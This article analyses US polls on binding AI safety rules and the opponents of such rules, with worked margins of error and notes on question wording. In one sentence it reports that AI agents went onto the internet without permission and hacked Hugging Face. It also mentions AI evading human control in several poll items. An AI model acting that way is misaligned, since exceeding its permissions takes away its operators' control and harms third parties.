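# Public support for moderate AI safety rules, and why some technology advocates oppose them

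## The moderate position and how opinion on it is measured

Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments have argued over what developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have to do before releasing them. Pollsters have asked the public about this many times, and large majorities have usually favoured compulsory safety rules. A much smaller group of investors, company founders and libertarian writers opposes such rules. Most of the polling and organised opposition is American, so the evidence may not apply to countries that regulate differently.

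The debate intensified in September 2026. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8 and accused the leading firms of gambling with people's lives, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives then called for a slowdown.

### Four policies, from loosest to strictest

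Proposals for governing AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They fall roughly into four policies.

The loosest policy is to have no AI-specific rules. Ordinary law still applies, so fraud committed with the help of a model is still fraud, but the model's maker has no special duties. In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling organisation, offered voters a stark version of this policy: "All responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models" (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

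Voluntary commitments come next. A company may write its own safety standards or invite government experts to test a model before release, but nobody can penalise it if it later changes its mind.

Development continues under binding requirements, but developers of the most powerful systems must by law take certain precautions, and an authority can act against those who do not.

A pause or ban stops AI development, at least above some level of capability. The AI Policy Institute's version would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until further research proved them safe. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further. According to Texas Public Radio, he has called for an immediate pause until scientists establish clear safety rules, and for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in all domains.

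The line between binding requirements and a ban is less clear than the scale suggests. A law might allow a company to build a smarter-than-human system only once it can demonstrate control over it. If nobody knows how to demonstrate that, the requirement works as a ban until somebody finds out. A poll question about such a condition can therefore draw support both from people who want development to continue and from people who want it to stop.

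### What the moderate position contains

The moderate safety position is that development of powerful AI should continue, but under binding requirements. Its supporters differ on which requirements, but they usually favor most of the following.

Testing before release means checking whether a model could help carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether it could escape its operators' control. Independent review means that someone other than the developer runs or checks those tests. The review can end in either a report or a decision to permit or forbid the release, and the decision gives the reviewer far more power. Both are called pre-release review, so it helps to check which one a proposal or poll question refers to.

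Disclosure rules require companies to publish the results of safety tests. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) includes a typical survey item on making companies do this for their most powerful systems. Incident reporting rules require companies to disclose what goes wrong afterwards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such incidents, in which their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone onto the internet without permission and, in OpenAI's case, had hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

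Whistleblower protection exists because employees are often the only people who know about a safety problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons, would bar companies from retaliating against staff who report dangers to the government and override non-disclosure agreements that prevent such reports.

The moderate position also includes a means of shutdown. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the June survey, distinguishes three places where a control could sit. The first is the supply of specialised chips, which could be controlled through licences or through hardware that can provide evidence of how its owner uses it. The second is the deployed model, whose developer can cut off customers' access or restrict what the model does. The third is the data centre, where somebody can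 cut the power or the network connection. The institute's survey question about an "off switch" specified none of these, so respondents who agreed with it endorsed the goal but not a particular way of achieving it.

### Why some people dispute the word "moderate"

"Moderate" here means that a policy falls between voluntary promises and a ban, not that it is reasonable. Some people who want looser rules reject the label, as do some who want stricter ones.

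Technology libertarians, who hold that technology should develop with little or no prior government control, don't consider it moderate to let an official stop a company from publishing software. American software firms have mostly released their products without seeking permission, so to them compulsory review is a large change, and calling it moderate assumes the conclusion. This objection is strong against an approval system but much weaker against a duty to publish test results.

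Some safety advocates object that moderate rules do too little. *A guide to the AI tribes* (Justen) reports that when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that a pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down." Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Kaste (2025) that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. If they are right, testing and reporting rules will not prevent that.

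People in the middle find their view hard to name. The newsletter essay *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* expresses a wish for a short way to say that one wants more guardrails without being heard as calling for a government lockdown of AI research.

### Who the opponents are

The best-known opponents are venture investors, who make money by backing young companies. They include Marc Andreessen, head of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that their circle accuses safety advocates of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, focuses on small companies that cannot absorb the cost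 of compliance. These people also stand to profit if AI grows quickly, as The Standard points out, so their claims should be checked but not assumed false.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in late 2022 and favours developing AI as fast as possible. Justen, who discloses that a major backer of AI safety work funds his employer, traces the movement to an anonymous account on X whose author wrote of following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. Fewer people use the name now, but what journalists call the tech right has taken up much of the movement's outlook and added the nationalist argument that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

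Libertarian policy scholars reach a similar position without the cosmological claims. They start from permissionless innovation, the principle that new technologies should be allowed by default and harms dealt with after they appear. Under the opposing precautionary principle, possible serious harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. A scholar can support permissionless innovation while expecting rather little from AI.

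Some open-source developers object for a more practical reason. Anyone can download their models, and the developers cannot shut down copies running on other people's computers or report on what those copies do. They may therefore be unable to obey a shutdown rule written for companies that run their own services. These developers might accept testing but still oppose a bill that includes such a rule.

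Others doubt the danger itself. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with two of the scientists now warning about AI, and he has for years called their fears of extinction overblown. His argument and Tan's need separate answers, because evidence that the danger is real would count against LeCun's but would not address Tan's point about small companies.

### Random samples and volunteers

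To judge how much of the public holds the moderate position, readers need to know something about how pollsters find people. For a probability sample, pollsters draw names, addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. For an opt-in panel, survey companies recruit volunteers through advertisements, reward websites and self-enrolment. In both cases pollsters then weight the answers, so if the sample has too few young men, each young man's answers count for more.

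Weighting corrects only for the traits a pollster weights on. In 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, measured how much error remains by giving the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples and comparing the results with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government statistics. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels.

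Enns and Marshall (2026) dispute the ranking in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that random selection no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample. Pew itself notes that probability samples have not had their usual advantage in recent election polls. Pollsters can check election polls against the result, but there is no official count of how many Americans want AI companies to test their models, so nobody knows the size or direction of the error on that question.

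### A worked margin of error

Newspapers usually boil a poll's reliability down to one number, the margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, at the customary 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share giving a certain answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters generally quote that value. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Putting 0.5 and 1,007 into the formula gives about 3.1 percentage points.

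The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The gap is probably due to weighting, which makes the result depend more on the few people whose answers count for more. The American Association for Public Opinion Research warns in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that such "design effects" can enlarge the margin substantially. Squaring the ratio of 4.2 to 3.1 gives about 1.85, so the survey is as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 545 people, a little over half the number interviewed.

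The same calculation works for other polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI and published a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of error of 3.48 points, almost exactly what the formula gives. Fox News reported a margin of 3 points for an AI poll of 1,002 voters, but that figure assumes a simple random sample and makes no allowance for weighting. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the Fox poll above the institute's because of its smaller margin. In every poll, margins are larger for subgroups. The institute's sample included about 339 Republicans, and if weighting reduced precision as much for them as for the full sample, their margin is around 7 points.

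The margins of error of 3.1 and 4.2 points do not account for the bias of a volunteer sample. The institute bought its respondents from opt-in panels, and AAPOR holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to such polls. AAPOR (2016) allows pollsters to publish a measure of precision for them if they describe the statistical model behind it, but the institute's methodology section lists only the weighting variables and describes no such model. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* shows that a poll with a margin of 3 points and an upward bias of 10 will usually produce estimates between 7 and 13 points too high. Interviewing more volunteers would narrow that range without reducing the bias.

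*Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) describes a proposal, based on more than 4,000 American state-level polls, to double the published margin of error. For the institute's survey, the doubled margin would be about 8 points. A policy with 75% support would still have a clear majority after that correction, but one with 52% might not have a majority at all.

### Sponsors and wording

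Organisations with a stake in the result pay for many AI polls. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, polled the home districts of two members of Congress whose bill it was fighting and announced "widespread opposition" there. Common Sense Media published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* in the same month that it led 77 organisations in opposing the ban. A sponsor can shape the outcome without falsifying anything, because it chooses the subject and wording and can withhold answers it dislikes. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own June questionnaire, but it published the full wording, so readers can judge the questions.

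People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Asking people whether they agree or disagree that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" encourages this habit. In opt-in panels, people who click through surveys for the reward make the problem worse. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) studied 11,114 respondents from Cint, which also supplied the institute's panel, and found that 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Before any screening, 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. Questions designed to catch such people cut that share to 1%, but Mercer warns that many ordinary attention checks miss them. The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed its own checks, which probably reduced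 their effect on the results. Bogus respondents on this scale could add several points to a large majority, but the majority would exist without them.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, so they can't simply agree with a single statement. However, careless respondents favour whichever answer comes first. On a two-option question about immigration, Mercer found that 43% chose one position when it was listed first and 34% when it was listed second. Pollsters can balance this effect by rotating the order, but the result still depends on which alternatives they offer. Binding rules may look sensible beside "no regulation" and heavy-handed beside a well-run voluntary scheme.

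Many respondents also first hear of the policy from the survey question. The institute told voters that White House officials were considering a formal safety review, gave them a sentence of argument from each side, and asked for their opinion. Only 15% chose "not sure," though some of the other 85% probably had no view before they were asked. Opinions formed on the spot can still reflect a lasting attitude, such as a general wish that someone should check dangerous products, but they may change when people hear new arguments from a campaign.

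Polls of this kind record which side people take but provide little information about salience, which is how much the issue matters to them when they vote or rank their concerns. The institute asked whether AI would become a more important political issue, but a person can predict that for the country while caring mainly about grocery prices. Measuring salience requires asking voters to weigh AI against their other concerns.

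## Gallup's question: safety rules or faster development

Americans were cautious about AI well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported that 82% of adults surveyed in 2018 agreed that AI and robots need careful management. The statement was easy to agree with because it named no rule and no tradeoff. In 2025 the polling company Gallup gave the public a harder choice, between safety rules and faster development.

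### What Gallup found

Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025) reports that 3,128 US adults answered online in April and May 2025. They belonged to a panel that Gallup recruits at random.

Respondents chose between two priorities for the government. One was to "maintain rules" for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. The other was to develop those capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents. SCSP's mission gives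 it no obvious reason to want this result.

Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety and security need rules of some kind, but they agreed much less on who should write them. Some 54% wanted the US government to make rules for AI companies, 53% wanted the companies to agree on a shared set, and 16% would let each company write its own. The shares total more than 100%, so many people must have picked more than one answer. The 54% is a better measure of support for the moderate position than the 97%, because that position calls for binding rules. Asked who should test AI before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government, and 37% each company.

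Among the same respondents, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% and 79% add up to 159%, at least 59% of adults must have held both views. But "important" covers a wide range of feeling. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June 2026 how much it matters that the US leads the world in AI, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. Gallup's 79% is close to Pew's top three answers combined, so it probably includes many people who would like an American lead but would not give up much for it.

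Trust in AI partly explains which option people chose. Of those who preferred safety rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred faster development. If people came to trust AI more, the majority for rules might shrink. But Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a follow-up survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, reports that use of AI had risen considerably in a year while trust remained low and largely unchanged.

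### What the wording leaves open

The word "maintain" in Gallup's question implies that rules already exist. In the spring of 2025, no federal law in the United States required developers to test frontier models, but a respondent could easily have assumed that one did. People generally prefer keeping a protection to losing one, so the wording probably increased support for the rules. The results also don't show which rules supporters want, because someone who thought the existing law was fine and someone who wanted government approval for every new model would have given the same answer.

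Gallup named no particular rule, and Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll did not explore which ones Americans would keep. Its question also combined AI safety with data security, a more familiar worry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas of life that AI might affect, and respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected harm. Some of Gallup's 80% may have been thinking about stolen passwords and hardly at all about biological weapons or systems that escape control.

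Slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly, and many don't. In the same Annenberg survey, 39% of adults expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative, and 18% expected it to be positive. People who expect harm lose nothing by choosing slower development, and may even welcome it.

Other pollsters have asked about a more serious drawback, falling behind China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the US might cede its lead in AI to China. Republicans were more reluctant than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach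 to developing AI, while two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A "careful approach" is as vague as Gallup's unnamed rules, but most voters chose it even though the alternative mentioned China.

People might find a delay in medicine harder to accept. Medical research was the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas in which a majority (57%) expected AI to do good. None of these pollsters asked whether people would keep safety rules if the rules delayed new treatments, which is close to the trade-off many opponents of regulation have in mind.

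A question that names benefits can also give quite a different impression of public opinion. The Cicero Institute (2025), a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, paid for a poll of voters in February 2025 about AI for "natural disaster prediction, air traffic safety, and government efficiency." Of those polled, 48% wanted it to be easier for companies to develop AI in such areas, and 21% wanted to keep things as they were. A person can hold this view and still want safety tests for frontier models, since most testing proposals aren't aimed at systems that forecast floods. But an advocate on either side could mislead people by quoting only one of these polls, even if the numbers were accurate.

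### The 2026 surveys beside Gallup's

Four pollsters returned to the subject in 2026 with different questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked respondents to judge what the government had done so far. Fox News (2026) asked voters what regulation should prioritize. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) described three specific requirements and asked about each. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked about stricter regulation in October. In the table, D stands for Democrats and R for Republicans.

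| Pollster and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults from a random-sample panel | Maintain safety and data rules though AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% rules (D 88%, R 79%), 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens from a random-sample panel | Government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65% too little (D 77%, R 53%), 8% too much, 26% about right |
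| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a voter file | Regulation should put protecting the public interest first, or promoting innovation | 80% public interest (D 83%, R 77%), 19% innovation |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults from a panel recruited partly at random and partly online | Support or oppose making companies disclose safety-test results | 89% support (D 90%, R 88%) |
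| Same survey | Same sample | Support or oppose independent review before deployment | 89% support (D 91%, R 87%) |
| Same survey | Same sample | Support or oppose federal power to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% support (D 83%, R 80%) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | National Ipsos poll | Stricter regulation of AI | D 80%, R 61% |

Verasight's party figures come from its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), which puts support for the blocking power at 81%. This differs from 80% only because of rounding.

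Gallup, Annenberg and Fox all found majorities on the side of caution among respondents drawn at random, not from volunteer panels. The figure was 80% in the Gallup and Fox polls and lower in Annenberg's. Annenberg's figure changed little when it repeated its question in June and July 2026, with 68% answering "too little" and 8% "too much." The rise of 2.5 points was well within the margin of error.

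Fox's 80% is weaker evidence of support for safety rules than its size suggests. "Protecting the public interest" describes the purpose of nearly every regulation, and a person could believe that innovation is in the public interest. The same poll has a better measure of demand for action. In it, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, though this doesn't show what they want the government to do.

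Verasight's questions are the most specific of the group, and two of them come close to the testing and disclosure rules in the moderate position. Their weakness is that respondents had to support or oppose each rule and could not say they were unsure. In the same survey, Verasight also asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes. It let respondents say they were unsure on that question, and 35% did. Some of the 89% would presumably have said the same if they had been given the option.

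Another item in the survey gives a rough idea of how readily people support proposals to restrain AI companies. Verasight described a bill that would make the companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% of respondents who saw it attributed only to "a Senator" were in favour. That is far more drastic than making companies publish test results, and few voters can have thought hard about it. The 89% support for disclosure is therefore less remarkable than it looks, though the extra 20 points suggest that people were distinguishing between the two proposals.

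### Why named safeguards do better than "regulation"

Support for disclosure and independent review in Verasight's poll is more than 20 points higher than Annenberg's 65%. Much of that gap comes from the answers people could choose. Annenberg let people say that the government had done about the right amount, and 26% did, while Verasight offered no such middle answer. Someone who thinks current regulation is adequate may see no harm in making a company publish its test results, and would then count toward Verasight's majority but not Annenberg's.

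The share of outright opponents hardly changes from poll to poll. In Annenberg's survey 8% said the government had done too much, in Gallup's 9% chose speed over rules, and in Verasight's 11% opposed disclosure. The difference between a 65% majority and an 89% majority therefore comes mostly from people in the middle, who will accept a particular safeguard but don't feel that AI in general needs more regulation. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about the overall amount of regulation in spring 2026 and got a result between the two, with 75% wanting AI to be more regulated (48% much more and 27% somewhat more).

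The content of the questions also matters. A question about disclosure specifies what would happen and that the duty would fall on AI companies with the most powerful systems. Respondents asked about "regulation" have to imagine the details, and some will imagine paperwork for small firms or officials who don't understand computers. Pew found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively (The Next Web, 2026). Gallup's results on testing are consistent with this doubt, as respondents preferred independent experts to the government as testers by 24 points. People who distrust both the companies and the government can still support a review by somebody else.

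Support also changes with the stated purpose of regulation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes an August 2025 poll for Reuters in which 68% said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% said it should do so to ensure economic stability. The seven-point difference is modest, but only the reason for regulating had changed.

Support for letting the government block an AI system depends on how the question is worded. When Verasight asked about blocking a system "if it is found to pose a risk," 80% agreed. That condition skips the hardest part, which is establishing the risk, because in practice the company will often deny that its system is dangerous. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and the companies disagree, only 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. Most of the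 rest were not sure. Most Americans would let officials stop a model that everyone knows is dangerous, but fewer have decided who should determine whether it is.

### Where the parties separate

Democrats and Republicans differ by only two to four points on Verasight's three safeguards. The gap is six points in the Fox poll, nine in Gallup's, 19 in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll and 24 in Annenberg's. The surveys used different samples, so the exact order is not very reliable, but the parties are clearly closest on named safeguards and furthest apart on the overall amount of regulation.

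Aversion to government power cannot be the whole explanation, because 80% of Republicans supported the blocking proposal in Verasight's poll, which explicitly gives federal officials that power.

Annenberg's full results suggest a better explanation. In its spring survey, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to say that the government had done too much to regulate AI (7% against 9%), but they were more likely to say it had done about the right amount (38% against 13%). A Republican president was in office at the time. A question about whether "the government" has done enough is partly about his performance, and many voters will answer it as supporters or opponents of his party, whereas a question about independent review doesn't ask them to judge the president.

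Attaching a politician's name to a proposal can have a similar effect. For the stock-transfer bill, Verasight told a random half of its sample that the sponsor was Senator Bernie Sanders. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. Each half included fairly few Republicans, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller than 11 points, but a drop is unsurprising. Safety rules could lose Republican support in the same way if voters came to associate them with the Democrats.

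Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. AI regulation also had the largest share of people answering "about the same" (24%).

The parties differ more on foreign cooperation. Fox found that six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred it to act independently. In Gallup's survey, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies. An international agreement on AI testing might therefore lack the support in both parties that a proposal for the same tests at home starts with.

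### Are the young more worried or less?

The survey results on age seem to conflict. Fox found that 66% of voters under 30 would put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Yet Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Someone could cite the first result to argue that young people are relaxed about AI, or the second to argue that they are turning against it.

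Older people are more worried than younger people about AI catastrophes. In Verasight's survey, 56% of those aged 65 and over were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, compared with 34% of those under 30. For AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, the figures were 59% and 34%. Older people were also more likely to support the corresponding rules. Disclosure of safety tests had the support of 96% of the oldest group and 83% of the youngest.

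Younger people are more pessimistic when asked about AI's general effect on society or the companies behind it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Gallup found that only 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, compared with 27% of all adults.

Surveys give mixed results on whether young adults are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Generation Z, the youngest adults, as the most pessimistic, and Annenberg found a similar pattern. But in Gallup's survey, adults under 30 were slightly less likely than adults overall to expect fewer jobs (75% against 79%), and Verasight found almost no difference between young and old in concern about job losses. Questions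 about respondents' own jobs don't allow a useful comparison between age groups, since most people over 65 have retired.

When pollsters ask directly about government action, the age gap mostly disappears. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of people under 30 and 70% of those over 65 said the government had done too little. The older group had been slightly ahead in the spring, but each survey included only about 200 people under 30, so neither lead means much. In Verasight's poll, 80% of the youngest group and 84% of the oldest supported the blocking power. The youngest group was somewhat more willing to give the government the final say over the companies (58% against 52%).

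Uchida reports that only 26% of adults under 30 thought it very important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, compared with 64% of those 65 and over. Fox's result is therefore hard to explain as youthful enthusiasm for an AI race. "Promoting innovation" may appeal to people starting their careers, or younger voters may be more suspicious of whoever gets to define the public interest. We can't tell from the Fox poll which explanation is right, and its under-30 group was probably small.

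## The June 2026 survey: standards, a ban or no rules

Gallup asked people to choose between unspecified rules and speed. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose among specific policies, including a ban. The results help show whether people who want AI regulated would prefer to stop it.

### The three policies

The two extreme policies were "no regulation," which made users alone responsible for anything illegal, and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's.

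The third, "regulatory guardrails," is close to the moderate position. It would require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including protections against "extreme risks." The question's examples of these risks were people using AI to create bioweapons and AI evading human control.

Voters compared two policies at a time. They chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, standards over the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. In each comparison, between 13% and 20% were unsure.

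Clear majorities in both parties preferred standards to either alternative. Among Democrats, 82% chose standards over no regulation and 64% chose them over the ban. Among Republicans, the shares were 77% and 69%. The parties differed more when choosing between the ban and no regulation, with 73% of Democrats but only 56% of Republicans preferring the ban.

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of the unregulated option. That is more plausible than reading it as public demand for a ban, because the ban lost to standards by 45 points. A campaigner for a ban could still quote the 63% on its own to suggest such demand.

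### What it means to beat every rival

Standards beat both a ban and no regulation in head-to-head majority comparisons, making them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. The ban also beat no regulation. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that such a winner may not exist. Even when every voter has a consistent ranking, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

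A Condorcet winner can be the first choice of only a few voters. Suppose 45 out of 100 voters like the ban best, 40 like no regulation best, and both groups rank standards second. Only the remaining 15 like standards best. In head-to-head votes, standards would still beat the ban by 55 to 45 and no regulation by 60 to 40.

The survey results don't fit that story. Anyone who liked the ban best should have chosen it over standards, but only 21% did. By the same reasoning, no more than 8% can have liked no regulation best. Standards got 78% in one question and 66% in the other, which add up to 144%, so at least 44% of voters must have chosen standards both times. Unless many people answered inconsistently, standards were the most common first choice.

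An earlier AI Policy Institute poll asked voters to choose among four approaches, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% chose mandatory safety measures. That option was stricter than the one in the June survey because it would have required a government board to certify each new model before its release.

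None of these results measures how strongly people feel. In a pairing, a voter with a slight preference counts as much as one with a strong preference. Other polling suggests that many of these preferences are mild. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Some of those voters may doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Even so, it would be odd to believe firmly in such a danger and still rank it below two ordinary issues.

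### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The institute asked voters eight questions about federal oversight. In five, voters chose between oversight and a looser alternative. In each of the other three, they said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | For alternative, or opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
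| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Focus more on safety review | Focus more on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, likened to drug approval | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Formal review created by executive order | Oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% |
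| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Strangely, government testing came last. The question described testing that was already happening with the companies' cooperation, yet it had 12 points less support than a bill that would force companies to run tests. One possible reason is that government experts would do the testing, whereas under the bill the companies would do it themselves. That would fit the doubts about government competence in other polls. Party may also have mattered, because a Republican administration was running the programme, which 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported.

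The AI Policy Institute presents the range from 59% to 78% as evidence that support persists when the wording changes. Its methodology section mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people see different versions of a question. But AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists about 1,007 answers to each of six of the eight questions, so nearly everyone seems to have answered all six. The questions are also numbered consecutively. Someone who has just supported a safety review will probably want to sound consistent a minute later, so the eight results shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations.

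### The off switch

The survey's highest figures come from three agree-or-disagree statements. Voters agreed by 86% to 6% that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

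People tend to agree with statements they are shown in a survey, which has probably inflated support for all three statements. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a voter who doubted the risk but was happy for Congress to look into it could not answer accurately. A pollster could measure the inflation by showing half the sample an opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build such systems without first proving they can control them, but the AI Policy Institute published no such test.

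The testing bill allows a rough comparison, since the institute supplied an argument from each side. Support was 71%, 11 to 15 points lower than agreement with the three statements. Some of that gap must come from the difference in policies, so the effect of the format could be smaller than the gap, and it is very unlikely to explain a majority of 86% to 6%.

The 82% agreement can be reconciled with the 21% who chose a ban over standards, even though making companies wait until they can demonstrate control is a kind of ban. The statement covered only AI smarter than humans, while the ban would have stopped anything more powerful than today's models. The standards option also included protection against AI evading human control, so many voters could reasonably have thought standards were enough.

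### Data centres with and without safeguards

The institute ran a similar test on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. When voters chose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the second option included safeguards on the AI systems, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centres. Voters preferred data centres with safeguards to those without by 73% to 6%.

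The ban lost a third of its support, even though AI safeguards do nothing about noise, water or electricity bills. Some voters may have objected mainly to the AI rather than the building. But the safeguards option also mentioned job protections such as worker retraining, which may have led some people to switch.

The lead of 9 points is much less secure than the leads in the main pairings. The margin of error for the gap between two answers to one question is

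1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*).

With shares of 47% and 38% and the effective sample of about 545 people calculated earlier, the margin of error on the lead is about 7.7 points. The true lead could therefore be little more than one point, even if the panel is unbiased.

Democrats split evenly between a regulated data centre and a ban, 44% to 44%, and independents split almost evenly, 42% to 41%. The regulated data centre led overall because Republicans chose it 54% to 29%. The AI Policy Institute makes support look stronger when it writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from a question where the only alternative was a data centre without guardrails.

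An October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos also suggests caution. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

### Would a libertarian accept the "no regulation" option?

The survey's no-rules option probably doesn't describe what most libertarians believe. It placed "all responsibility" for illegal activity on users, which a voter could easily have taken to mean immunity for AI companies. Such immunity is a special privilege, not an absence of regulation. Many libertarians think the law should punish the person who misuses a tool and leave its maker alone, but few believe a maker should never answer for harm. Permissionless innovation depends on courts dealing with harms after they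 appear, and ordinary law lets victims sue a company that designs a product carelessly or lies about it.

The survey also gave voters no reason to choose the no-rules option. The AI Policy Institute's description of standards mentioned bioweapons, but not faster medical research or the cost of compliance for small companies. None of the three main pairings included an argument against standards, although the institute says the survey's central questions presented regulation together with the counterargument. Several other questions did so.

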